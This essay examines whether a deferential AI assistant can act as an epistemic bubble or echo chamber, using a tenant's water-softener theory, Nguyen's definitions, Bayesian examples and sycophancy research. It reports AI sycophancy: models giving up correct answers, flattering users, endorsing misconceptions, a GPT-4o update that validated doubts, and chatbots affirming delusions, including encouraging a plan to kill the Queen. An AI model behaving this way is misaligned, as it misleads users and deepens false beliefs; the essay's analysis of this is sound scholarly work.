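# Can an AI assistant that defers to its user act as an echo chamber of one?

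## What deference, epistemic bubbles and echo chambers are

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that a company has trained to answer people in conversation. Suppose a tenant has slept badly ever since the landlord installed a water softener, and tells the assistant that the softened water must be the cause. The assistant answers, "That makes sense. Softened water does contain more sodium, and you know your own body best." The remark about sodium is true, but it gives very little support to the tenant's theory, which is doubtful. The tenant still becomes more confident in the theory and feels they have had a second opinion.

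One reply of this sort does little harm. But someone who takes every half-formed belief to the same agreeable assistant might eventually be cut off from correction, as followers of a partisan radio host or a cult can be. Social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another, distinguishes two ways this happens. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear opposing voices, while in an echo chamber they hear them but have learned not to trust them. Philosophers and media scholars developed both ideas to describe groups. Whether either structure can form around one person and a machine is a harder question, and much of the answer depends on how the terms are defined.

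### Deferring on goals, on values and on facts

An assistant defers when it yields to its user, whether on a goal, a taste, a value or a fact. If the tenant wants a stiff letter to the landlord and the assistant writes one, although a friendly letter would probably work better, it defers on a goal. If it goes along with the tenant's preference for tea made with hard water, it defers on a taste, and if it goes along with the tenant's view that landlords owe their tenants a say in such works, it defers on a value. If it accepts the tenant's claim that the water causes the bad sleep, it defers on a question of fact, and the answer to that question doesn't depend on what the tenant wants. From here on, "deference" means yielding on facts unless otherwise stated.

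In practice, these kinds of deference mix. A letter demanding the removal of the softener on medical grounds assumes the medical claim is true, so an assistant that writes it without questioning that claim defers on a fact as well as a goal. Deferring on a fact is not always a mistake, since the tenant knows better than any assistant what time the lights went out. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count agreement as a failure only where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Their grading scheme has separate labels for claims that rest on faith or values and for private experiences that nobody else can check.

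### What researchers mean by sycophancy

Sycophancy is the usual name for excessive deference, which means agreeing with, validating or flattering a user more than the evidence or the merits of the case support. In ordinary English, a sycophant praises the powerful for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped this motive and use the word for a pattern in what a model writes, but they agree less than one might expect on which behaviours count. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours in them by whether the reply favours the user's position or the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly. The table shows how many of the papers deal with each behaviour; some deal with several.

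| What the reply favours | Explicitly | Implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that someone could check | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion, value or interpretation | Adopts the user's view (30) | Selects evidence, hedges or omits alternatives to suit the user's leaning (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Praises or flatters (12) | Lowers its standards or conveys deference (1) |
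| The user's feelings | Endorses them whether or not they are warranted (11) | Holds back feedback that might upset (5) |

Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours on a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all of the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they could differ widely over how sycophantic a given behaviour was. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.18, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They agreed most about siding with a user's position, which scored about the same whether the model did it openly (1.13 on average) or by framing and omission (1.20). Explicit flattery of the user averaged 1.15, compared with 0.14 for implicit flattery.

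This muddle makes it hard to tell how sycophantic a particular assistant is. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but the least sycophantic in ELEPHANT, which tests for social validation in advice-giving. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests measuring different cells of the table. They also describe a stricter standard that Atwell and colleagues proposed in 2025, under which a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further towards the user's view than an ideally rational reasoner would on the same evidence. This standard handles well the fact that a user's opinion is itself some evidence, but applying it requires working out how far the ideal reasoner would move.

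The upper half of the table matters most for epistemic bubbles and echo chambers, and the implicit column matters more than its paper counts suggest. The assistant in the opening example told the tenant nothing false about sodium, but it left out every other reason why a person might sleep badly.

### How training on human ratings encourages it

The standard explanation for why assistants defer to users starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A company shows people pairs of replies to the same prompt and asks which is better. It trains a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the assistant so that its replies score highly with the preference model. If the raters even slightly favour replies that agree with whoever wrote the prompt, the preference model will tend to score those replies higher, and training will push the assistant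 towards them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) checked 15,000 of these comparisons for this bias. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply won, although no single feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage. They also tested the preference model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually beat the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time.

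A small lean can be enough. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that the direction in which training pushes a model depends on a covariance: how far, among the replies the model would have given before this training, endorsing the user's belief goes together with a high score. If *p* is the share of those replies that endorse the belief, the covariance equals

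*p*(1 − *p*) × (average score of endorsing replies − average score of the others).

So whenever endorsing replies score even slightly higher on average, training initially pushes the model towards more endorsement. A version of this happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

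In the newest test of this account, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large sets of human comparisons and found that raters preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in all three sets, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, raters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while those in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries, slightly disfavoured it. So raters do not always prefer flattery, and much depends on who they are and what the company asks them. This is compatible with the result of Shapira and colleagues, which holds even if the gap is small. Sycophancy also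 has other sources, since Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before the reinforcement stage began. Still, 88.7% of the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed regard preference training as the primary cause.

### Epistemic bubbles

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen complained that people writing about social media used the two terms interchangeably, and he defined each precisely. An epistemic bubble is a social structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission". Coverage means how completely the testimony that reaches a person represents what the wider community has to offer. It is a property of the whole network, so it can be poor even when every member is reliable. Nguyen imagines someone who gets all their news from intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. That person would hear everything about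 new opera but nothing about rap or their country's slide into fascism.

Nobody in that circle has lied or warned anyone against other sources. Bubbles form because people seek out like-minded people, often for good social reasons, and because something else, such as a state censor or a personalised search engine, filters what reaches them. One variety is the "filter bubble" described by the writer Eli Pariser, which technology creates. Nguyen adds that a person who does not know how far a search engine has tailored its results cannot allow for the tailoring.

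Missing voices cause a second problem, which Nguyen calls bootstrapped corroboration. Other people's agreement is normally a good reason to hold a belief more firmly, but only if it adds evidence. Wittgenstein's example is a reader who looks through many copies of one newspaper and takes each as fresh confirmation of the headline. Agreement among disciples who repeat whatever Guru Jane says likewise adds no new evidence. The mistake can also arise without any copying. Suppose someone believes that the Paleo diet is best and chooses trusted advisers because they believe it too. Each may have reached the view independently, but the selection guaranteed that they would agree, so their unanimity on Paleo should count for much less than it would in a group chosen on some other basis.

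Agreement supports a belief to the degree that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. The second copy of the newspaper would match the first whether or not the story was true, so it adds no support. The same goes for an assistant that would have endorsed the tenant's theory whatever the cause of the bad sleep, and any confidence the tenant gains from that endorsement is bootstrapped. Nguyen, citing work by David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, does not condemn all dependent agreement. Most scientists who accept climate change have not analysed the data themselves, but their agreement still carries weight because they have good grounds for choosing which specialists to trust.

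### Echo chambers

The account of echo chambers goes back to *Echo Chamber* (2008), by the political communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella. They studied the radio host Rush Limbaugh, Fox News and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*, and argued that these outlets formed a "self-protective enclave" that shielded conservatives from other sources of information. One of their cases is the uproar after Senator Trent Lott seemed to endorse Strom Thurmond's segregationist past. Limbaugh called the remarks indefensible but said there was a double standard, and conservative media then accused the mainstream press of hypocrisy while using its reports when convenient. Their audience still got mainstream news, but it also got a reason to discount the people who produced it.

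Nguyen defines an echo chamber as an epistemic community that "creates a significant disparity in trust" between members and non-members. The community creates this trust gap by discrediting outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest and by amplifying the credentials of insiders. To belong, a person must also agree with some core set of beliefs, including beliefs that support the gap. The gap reinforces itself because insiders keep telling each other not to trust outsiders, and this distrust prevents outsiders from correcting them.

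Terms such as "community" and "members" fit a lone user and an assistant awkwardly. Jamieson and Cappella's older wording, quoted in Publishers Weekly's review of *Echo Chamber*, is looser. It describes a "bounded, enclosed media space" that can magnify messages and insulate them from rebuttal, and such a space might have a single occupant. Nguyen had also written earlier about "personal" echo chambers, which one well-meaning person can create alone. These arise in fields where no empirical test shows who is really an expert, perhaps ethics and aesthetics, so a person's own errors guide the choice of whom to trust. The 2018 article distinguishes them from the "social" kind it defines, which it describes as malicious and essentially social, and leaves combining the two ideas to later work.

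### Disarming the critics in advance

Echo chambers, unlike bubbles, can also prepare their members to dismiss outside criticism before they hear it. In Nguyen's toy example, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars have taken over the mind of every human outside the group, and that the ghosts will call its members lunatics because they hate the group for knowing the truth. When an outsider does call them lunatics, the criticism loses its force because the leader predicted it, and the successful prediction makes the followers trust the leader more. Endre Begby named this technique in *Evidential Preemption* (2021). A speaker asserts something and warns that the hearer will meet contrary evidence, implying that the evidence is misleading or that the speaker has already allowed for it. Begby calls the manipulative use of this technique "epistemic grooming" but grants that it also has honest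 uses, such as guiding a person of limited expertise through a complicated body of evidence.

Suppose the tenant is 80% confident that the water is to blame, and thinks a doctor would dismiss the theory with a probability of 20% if it were true and 80% if it were false. If a doctor dismisses it, the tenant's confidence should fall to 50% by Bayes' rule. Now suppose the assistant had already told the tenant that doctors always dismiss environmental causes. If the tenant believes this and so thinks a dismissal is 80% likely even if the theory is true, the doctor's opinion should leave their confidence at 80%. If the tenant came to think that doctors are especially likely to dismiss such theories when they are true, with a probability of, say, 95%, the dismissal would raise their confidence to 83%, a milder version of the Martian ghost story.

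Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, objects that the warning has no rational force of its own. If a passer-by says that the US Supreme Court was wrong to overturn *Roe v. Wade* and that others will defend the decision, it would be absurd to dismiss a second passer-by who defends it just because the first predicted the disagreement. The same words from a professor of constitutional law might well justify ignoring a television pundit, though not another scholar of equal standing, but the justification comes from the professor's expertise. The arithmetic supports Butzer. A bare forecast of disagreement makes a doctor's dismissal less surprising, but it gives the tenant no reason to raise their estimate of how likely a dismissal would be if the theory were true. To raise that estimate, the tenant has to accept the story about doctors on the word of somebody they already trust.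 A reasonable user would therefore trust an assistant's warnings about outside sources about as much as they already trusted the assistant.

Nguyen's definition of an echo chamber does not require such a mechanism, but he reports never having come across a plausible real echo chamber without one. The article's example is Pizzagate, the theory that a Washington pizza restaurant hid a child sex-trafficking ring. A believer, Edgar Welch, entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to police. Members of his online forum decided that he was a paid actor and took the episode as further proof of the conspiracy.

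In a healthy community, regular objections limit how far anyone will trust a single person or group. An epistemic bubble lets in fewer objections, so that trust tends to grow. An echo chamber discredits outsiders, so their objections no longer limit trust in insiders, which can grow indefinitely into what Nguyen calls runaway credence.

### Why exposure separates the two

Distinguishing epistemic bubbles from echo chambers is useful in practice because they call for different remedies. Exposure to the missing evidence can burst a bubble, because the person inside has no prior reason to reject it. The same exposure may strengthen an echo chamber, whose members expect hostile evidence and have learned to dismiss it. Jamieson and Cappella found that Limbaugh's listeners could keep their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views. Nguyen proposes that members of an echo chamber decide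 afresh whom to trust, a much more drastic remedy than exposure. Because echo chambers can survive exposure to opposing views, Nguyen also rejects a popular argument that they are a myth. The argument relies on several studies showing that liberals and conservatives visit many of the same news sites, which is evidence against bubbles but has no bearing on echo chambers.

By that reasoning, a record of what an assistant tells its users, or of which other sources they read, could reveal an epistemic bubble. Identifying an echo chamber would also require measuring how much users trust those other sources and whether that trust falls.

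A user who hears good contrary evidence and dismisses it is not necessarily in an echo chamber. Belief polarization, in which people's beliefs become more extreme or move further apart, sometimes happens even when everyone has seen the same evidence. Nguyen's explanation, taken from the philosopher Thomas Kelly, is that people examine arguments against a belief they already hold more closely than arguments for it. The order in which they meet the evidence therefore affects what they end up believing, though it shouldn't. This can happen to someone reading alone. The tenant might dismiss the doctor's opinion only because the idea about the water came first.

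## The view that a deferential assistant is an echo chamber

The tenant could dismiss the doctor's opinion without any help, but writers who call a deferential assistant an echo chamber think it adds something a book could not, a conversation partner whose replies build on the user's half-formed belief. The label is common. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London spoke of "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study of how people and models shift each other's opinions, warns of "personalized echo chambers", and *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, warns of a "digital echo chamber". These writers mostly mean that nothing in the conversation challenges the user. That is looser than Nguyen's definition, but there are better arguments for the label than this usage suggests.

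### Amplification in both directions

Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, ask whether doctors should recognise "AI psychosis" as a condition of its own. The popular term describes delusions that begin or get worse during long, intense use of a chatbot. The proposed mechanism combines sycophancy, which the paper traces to training on human ratings, with design that makes the assistant seem human. Turn by turn, the user shapes the assistant's replies, which then influence the user's beliefs. The same mechanism could also produce milder errors.

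A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. Once the tenant has blamed the water and the assistant has agreed, the assistant's next reply builds on both. If the tenant then mentions headaches, the assistant may well connect them with the water too, and the tenant may take that connection for granted in the next question.

Au Yeung and colleagues contrast this with a social media feed, where they think influence runs largely one way. That is a little too simple, because a feed also adapts to what its reader clicks on. But a feed can only choose among existing posts, and perhaps nobody has posted about water softeners and insomnia. An assistant can write the missing article in answer to a point the tenant has just made. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a feed, which selects information, and a model, which reflects and elaborates its user's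 existing outlook.

On this view, people give the replies so much weight because the assistant's design is human-like. Au Yeung and colleagues cite work by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, who found that people trusted a model more when it had a voice and when it called itself "I" rather than "the system". They also cite a study of 3,500 people in ten countries by Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, in which 68% rated GPT-4o as human-like and 90% as intelligent, largely because the conversation flowed and it seemed to understand their point of view. But the effect on trust varied sharply between cultures, so this half of the mechanism may be weak in some places. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, add that models mirror their users' wording, and suggest that mirroring, personalised content and sycophancy together produce an "amplification spiral".

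Both papers offer hypotheses. Au Yeung and colleagues say that the evidence so far consists of press stories, individual case reports and early observational data, and that nobody has shown that chatbots cause psychosis. A person who was already becoming ill might have delusions about a chatbot that didn't cause the illness. Dramatic cases are also more likely to reach journalists, and there are no good figures on how many people use chatbots just as intensely without harm. Even if the loop works as described, it explains how a belief grows stronger but not yet why the believer would stop trusting other people.

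### Hallucinating with an assistant

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, tries to explain what the user gets out of such a loop. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can extend across a person and the things or people they think with. The standard example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a museum's address in a notebook. He consults it almost as automatically as other people consult their memories, so on this theory the notebook is part of his remembering. Osler treats how far a tool becomes part of someone's thinking as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as how easily they can reach it, how much they trust it and how closely it fits them. A chatbot that remembers past conversations does well on all of these.

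If a tool can be part of someone's thinking, its errors can be too. Osler imagines an Otto who relies on a chatbot, which adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his favourite places and sends him searching all over Manhattan. She is more interested in the reverse case, where the user supplies the error and the chatbot affirms and builds on it. Her main example is a man whose companion chatbot encouraged his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II, but she also mentions people who get an assistant to confirm that they were the injured party in a break-up or the rational one in a family argument. In such cases, she argues, people "hallucinate *with* AI", because the false belief belongs to the user and the chatbot together.

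A notebook could have stored all of these beliefs, but according to Osler, it could not have made a private belief feel like a shared one. People constantly check their sense of reality against other people's. If Osler hears a ringing, she asks whether her partner hears it too, since it may be her tinnitus getting worse. People do the same with their interpretation of a quarrel at work. A chatbot can take the partner's place, even if the user firmly believes that it isn't a person, because it converses, remembers and seems to share the user's world. Osler calls it a "quasi-Other". It also writes like a reference book, so its agreement seems both friendly and authoritative.

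But the chatbot has only the user's word for the ringing. Osler describes asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts her account of the family and suggests talking to her mother, looking into Swiss law and hiring a lawyer.

That reply isn't obviously bad. A human lawyer might begin similarly, and Osler grants in Nautilus' *Why You're More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026) that an assistant would be useless if it questioned every personal remark. Any harm comes when the user remembers the conversation as one in which somebody else found the story credible. Osler's argument therefore holds only if users sometimes mistake accepting a premise in order to help for vouching for it. They probably do, but her evidence is a court case and press reports, and an experiment would be a better test.

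Osler compares this with cults and communities of conspiracy theorists, which can also sustain a shared delusion. Joining one usually takes effort or bad luck, because a believer has to find like-minded people or win others over. The chatbot agrees with the user from the start and is always available. She doubts that companies can fix the problem. They could make assistants less sycophantic and add fact-checking, but no assistant can look inside the mother's vault. In the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, a press release about the article, Osler says these systems lack the experience of the world needed to know when to go along with people and when to push back. She also expects companies to encourage intimate conversations, because those build attachment.

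### Personal echo chambers

The assistant cannot check Osler's hardest cases. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) deals with cases that the person seeking advice cannot check either. Usually a novice can tell a good expert from a bad one by the results, such as whether a mechanic gets the car started. Most people cannot interpret the results of particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anybody can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has no test that an outsider could use and no link to another field that has one. On an island, only people who already have some expertise can recognise it in others. His most likely examples are ethics and aesthetics.

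Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because the people who need it cannot tell who is qualified to give it. Nguyen thinks this goes too far, since hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. He describes a friend, Xiu, who keeps pointing out details in artworks that he had missed. Seeing them changes his view of the work, which gives him good reason to think that her eye is better than his. But he needs a fairly good eye himself to recognise this. Someone with bad judgement could go through the same steps just as sincerely, choose bad advisers and have their mistakes confirmed.

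Nguyen calls this trap a runaway personal echo chamber. People risk falling into it if they rely on other experts to check their own beliefs and abilities, judge those experts by the same beliefs and abilities, and can't independently notice when either has failed. This can happen without laziness, malice or manipulation, which makes it harder to cure than the uneven scrutiny Kelly describes, which people can reduce by examining arguments for their own side more closely. Nguyen reports that in Bert Baumgaertner's computer models, the radical remedy of listening to everybody instead of choosing advisers only helped if confident people also tended to be right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs were most entrenched.

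Nguyen's advisers are all human, so applying his argument to an assistant extends it. In one of his cases, a person's spouse has made a subtly hurtful remark. The person is unsure whether they are overreacting, so they call a trusted friend, Jenny. She agrees that the remark was malicious, and the person decides to raise it that evening. Nguyen finds it hard to imagine a moral life without this sort of corroboration. Suppose the person asks an assistant instead, and is already 70% sure the remark was malicious. They think there is a 50% chance that the assistant is perceptive, meaning it judges such remarks correctly 80% of the time, and a 50% chance that its verdicts are no better than a coin toss.

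The assistant agrees with them. By Bayes' rule, their confidence that the remark was malicious should rise to 81%. Their confidence that the assistant is perceptive should also rise, from 50% to 55%, because it gave the answer they already thought more likely. If they are 70% sure of their view at the start of each of ten separate quarrels, and the assistant agrees every time, they should end up 90% sure that it is perceptive. Its agreement in an eleventh would then raise their confidence in their view from 70% to 89%. Yet their only evidence that the assistant is perceptive is that it agrees with them, since nobody has tested its judgement.

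The calculation leaves out the possibility that the assistant would have agreed whatever the spouse had said. Users who consider this possibility should find it more plausible with each agreement, because a flatterer always agrees, while they would expect a perceptive adviser to agree only 62% of the time. Jenny could allay the suspicion by sometimes taking the spouse's side. So this kind of personal echo chamber can form only if the user doesn't know that the assistant is deferential, or forgets it during a quarrel. Users who remember avoid the false confidence, but they still don't know whether the remark was malicious. They could ask the spouse, but the quarrel is partly about how far to believe the spouse.

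Nguyen adds that most people are poor judges of their own conduct and rely partly on their friends' silence, assuming that somebody would have told them if they had behaved badly. An assistant that hears only one side of the story and rarely objects can be just as reassuring, but its silence is much weaker evidence that the user behaved well. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) mentions studies of advice on personal conflicts in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility or repair the conflict, and increased their preference for the assistant. These results roughly fit the extended argument, although preferring an assistant is not quite the same as trusting its judgement.

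### The three conditions of a social echo chamber

The tenant's theory is not on a cognitive island, since the tenant could test it by switching off the softener for a fortnight. A defender would therefore have to call the case a "social" echo chamber, the kind Nguyen says can exist in any empirical field. His definition combines a trust gap, the discrediting and boosting that create it, and agreement on core beliefs. Au Yeung and colleagues don't base their case on this definition, and neither does Osler, but a defender could try to show that a user and an assistant meet it.

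The trust gap is the easiest condition to meet, because it can widen when the user trusts the assistant more, even if they trust everyone else as much as before. The repeated quarrels show one way this might happen, and the mixture of authority and friendship that Osler describes is another. An agreeable assistant also raises few of the objections that normally limit trust. It is unclear how large the gap must be, since Nguyen gives no threshold and people in healthy communities also trust some sources far more than others.

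Discrediting is harder to show, because an assistant that agrees about the water has not said anything against doctors. But in many conversations, siding with the user means siding against somebody else. If the assistant agrees that the spouse was malicious, it gives the user a reason to discount the spouse's account. Users also bring their own distrust. If the tenant complains that the doctor never listens, an assistant that starts from this complaint has accepted a reason to ignore the doctor. One of Osler's examples is a person who uses a chatbot to work out how an election was stolen and who was responsible, and the resulting theory would probably include a list of people not to believe.

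In these cases the user starts the discrediting, and the assistant endorses and elaborates it. Nguyen's definition doesn't require any particular party to start it. He also says that people probably set up or maintain echo chambers on purpose, but that intent isn't necessary, so the assistant doesn't need a plan to isolate anyone. Flattery is enough to amplify insiders' credentials. "You know your own body best" makes the tenant an authority on the tenant's sleep, and the tenant may in turn come to regard the assistant as unusually perceptive. Nguyen also notes that Limbaugh's private language, full of new jargon and altered meanings, set his audience apart. The mirrored wording that Augustin and colleagues describe might do something similar on a small scale, although old friends also develop a private language.

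The problem with this defence is that a deferential assistant follows the user's views, whatever they are. If the user trusts doctors, it will speak well of doctors. It will discredit others only if the user starts with a grievance or suspicion, or develops one during the conversation, so at most some deferential conversations would count as echo chambers.

An assistant that always agrees seems to meet the last condition, agreement on core beliefs, automatically. A defender can add that users enforce this agreement, because they can rephrase a question, start a new conversation or switch to another product when they dislike an answer. When OpenAI released the less sycophantic GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained, and Live Science's *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows* reports that the company promised to make the model "warmer and friendlier". But some of the core beliefs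 must support the trust gap. "My assistant understands me and my doctor doesn't" would qualify, but "the water keeps me awake" would not. Calling the assistant a member is also odd, because members of a cult must accept the leader's creed and reject its rivals, whereas the same assistant may be telling the landlord that water softeners are harmless.

### Whether an echo chamber needs a community

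A user and an assistant would not look much like the community in Nguyen's definition, even if they met all three conditions. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025), which builds on his account, describes both bubbles and echo chambers as "inherently social and network-related".

The defender can reply that a community may be very small. Psychiatrists have long used the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share, and Au Yeung and colleagues consider a digital version of it the closest analogy to their cases, though perhaps not a complete one. Osler mentions couples who misremember an event together and grow more certain because each confirms the other. If two people in a remote house taught each other to distrust everyone else, it would be strange to say they were too few to form an echo chamber.

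It is still unclear whether the assistant counts as a second party. Osler's quasi-Other may be enough to explain why users can feel confirmed by something they know is not a person. But in the Nautilus interview she says that even people who reinforce our distorted beliefs have their own connection to the world, while a conversation with a chatbot always centres on the user. She sees this as a reason to worry more. That is reasonable, since a cult member may see something that shakes their faith and tell the others. The difference also supports part of the objection, because a structure organised around one person's point of view is not much of a community.

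Assistants also differ from cults in a more hopeful way, because they can give users ready access to opposing arguments, which few cults do. Osler grants that assistants draw on a shared body of human writing. The tenant's assistant has probably learned a good deal of ordinary sleep medicine and might explain it if the tenant asked for the case against the theory.

A defender who finds the community objection too strong can argue instead that the assistant is a personal echo chamber. This kind needs no community or discrediting, but it is most dangerous on cognitive islands, which may include much of what people confide to an assistant, such as what a spouse meant, whether they were a good friend or whether their poem is any good. Nguyen also describes "cognitive swamps", where outsiders can check the experts in principle, but the checks are so difficult or obscure that the field works like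 an island for a while. His example is high finance before the mortgage crash. The tenant's theory might also be in a swamp, because sleep varies from night to night and a tenant who expects to sleep better with the softener off may do so for that reason alone.

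## The view that it is an epistemic bubble or a third kind of structure

The tenant's assistant has said nothing against doctors. It mentioned sodium but left out coffee, worry, street noise and most of the other things that keep people awake. On a strict reading of Nguyen's definitions, this is closer to an epistemic bubble than to an echo chamber, because the problem is what the tenant doesn't hear. *Human-in-the-feedback-loop* (Humphreys, 2025) likens sycophantic models to epistemic bubbles and to other algorithmic loops that keep people from seeing beyond their own perspective.

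### What the assistant leaves out

An assistant's answers are filtered by both the company and the user. The company trains the assistant to please, and the tenant's wording determines which answer would please. This tailoring is hidden, as it is in a personalised search engine, because the tenant cannot see what the assistant would have said about sleep to someone who blamed the mattress.

Suppose that a month later a pharmacist tells the tenant that a glass of softened water contains very little extra sodium. People in a bubble who meet an outsider have, in Nguyen's words, "no background reason to dismiss them". The tenant may be embarrassed but can drop the theory. The bubble reading suits the many conversations in which the user has no grievance against anyone. It also allows for worse conversations, because Nguyen accepts that a community can practise both kinds of exclusion to varying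 degrees. The same assistant could leave one user in a bubble and help build an echo chamber around another who arrives furious with the doctor.

Whether a person is in an epistemic bubble depends on all their sources, and the assistant is only one of them. A tenant who also talks to a sister, a doctor and the neighbours is not in a bubble, however one-sided the assistant's replies are. The bubble reading therefore holds only if the assistant replaces those other sources or makes the tenant less likely to consult them. That is plausible for someone awake at two in the morning, but a reader could not tell this from a transcript of the conversation.

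Another objection is that if a bubble is a place where voices are missing, a person with an assistant is not in one, because the assistant can argue for almost any view on request. It can explain ordinary sleep medicine, whereas Nguyen's professors of aesthetics could not have explained rap if anyone had asked them.

But the assistant's ability to present opposing views makes no difference if the tenant never asks for them, and someone who has never heard that afternoon coffee can disturb sleep won't know to ask about it. Even if the tenant does ask, the opposing case may be presented weakly. *There is no fresh air* (Carey and Ventham, 2025) describes a woman called Mary, whose friends share her politics. One of them posts an article that sets out the other side's best arguments, in order to work out how to answer them. A believer might have put those arguments more forcefully. Similarly,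 an assistant that has agreed with the tenant for an hour might present the case against the water theory with a rebuttal attached. Carey and Ventham grant that people can argue well for views they don't hold, as university professors often have to, so the assistant's version won't necessarily be weak.

The stronger part of the objection is that the assistant gives the tenant what feels like a second opinion, which a person who merely lacks information doesn't have. Nguyen's account partly covers this under bootstrapped corroboration. But the Paleo dieter's hand-picked advisers are only bound to agree about Paleo and whatever follows from it. They may disagree with the dieter and with one another about vaccines, mortgages or the dieter's marriage. They also held their opinions before the dieter found them, whereas the assistant produces its opinion in response to the user's. It may agree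 with the tenant about the water and then about a quarrel with a colleague, so the tenant has to discount its agreement on every subject where the tenant's own view is apparent. This is the best reason to think that a deferential assistant creates something Nguyen's two categories don't quite describe.

### How much the agreement is worth

Law, statistics and philosophy all have rules for handling evidence that is not independent. On the standard view, which *The problem of dependency* summarises and then examines critically, such evidence is partly redundant, and people who overlook this become overconfident. Zach Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, gives a more exact rule. If two experts are on one side of a question and three on the other, a non-expert should consider not only the numbers but also whether the agreement on each side was predictable. If it was certain beforehand that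 the members of a group would agree, the group's opinion counts for no more than a single member's, whether it has two members or twenty.

If the assistant was bound to agree with the tenant, its agreement adds no evidence to the tenant's own opinion, though the tenant may feel that the two of them now outnumber the doctor. Asking again in a new conversation, or asking a rival company's assistant, adds little if the tenant uses the same leading words and both assistants tend to follow them. Asking what commonly causes bad sleep, without mentioning the water, helps more because the answer can't depend on a theory the assistant hasn't heard.

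Real assistants don't always agree with their users, so their agreement is usually some evidence that the user is right. Suppose the tenant is 50% confident in the water theory. On some questions the assistant assesses the evidence itself and reaches the right answer 80% of the time, and on the rest it just agrees. The table shows how confident the tenant should be after the assistant replies, calculated with Bayes' rule.

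| Share of questions the assistant assesses | Tenant's confidence if it agrees | Tenant's confidence if it objects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 60% | 20% |
| One in five | 53% | 20% |
| None | 50% | It never objects |

The more an assistant defers, the less its agreement is worth as evidence, but its objections remain just as informative. In this simple case the assistant objects only when it has assessed the evidence, so even a very deferential assistant's rare objections deserve full weight. The tenant mistakenly treats an assistant from the third row as if it belonged in the first. That mistake accounts for the difference between 53% and 80%, and the extra confidence is bootstrapped.

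Dependent agreement can still have value, as the example of the climate scientists showed. Nguyen takes this point from David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, who were challenging Alvin Goldman's view that all such agreement should be discounted. Its value depends on how people chose whom to follow. Suppose the tenant's sister, who has no medical training, repeats what a sleep clinic told her. If she chose the clinic carefully and would have stopped trusting it if its advice had failed, her agreement is evidence that the clinic is good. If she chose it for its waiting room, her agreement tells the tenant nothing beyond the clinic's own opinion.

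An assistant could in principle meet this condition. If it accepted a sleep nurse's theory about sleep but questioned the same theory from someone with no relevant knowledge, its agreement would at least show that the user seemed to know the subject. But *When the market asks no price*, an article that compares chatbot agreement to narcissistic mirroring, cites sycophancy research that examined models' internal mechanisms and found that models follow the opinion a user expresses, whatever expertise the user claims. If that holds for assistants generally, they follow people without the good reasons that Coady and Lackey have in mind. They do have such a reason to believe the tenant about what time the lights went out, but the tenant learns nothing from being believed about that.

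An agreeing reply can also contain information. Softened water contains sodium whatever the tenant thinks, though the assistant mentioned it because of the tenant's theory. Facts chosen to fit a user's theory are a separate source of error from bare agreement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) presents theory and experiments in which information fitted to people's hypotheses made them more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

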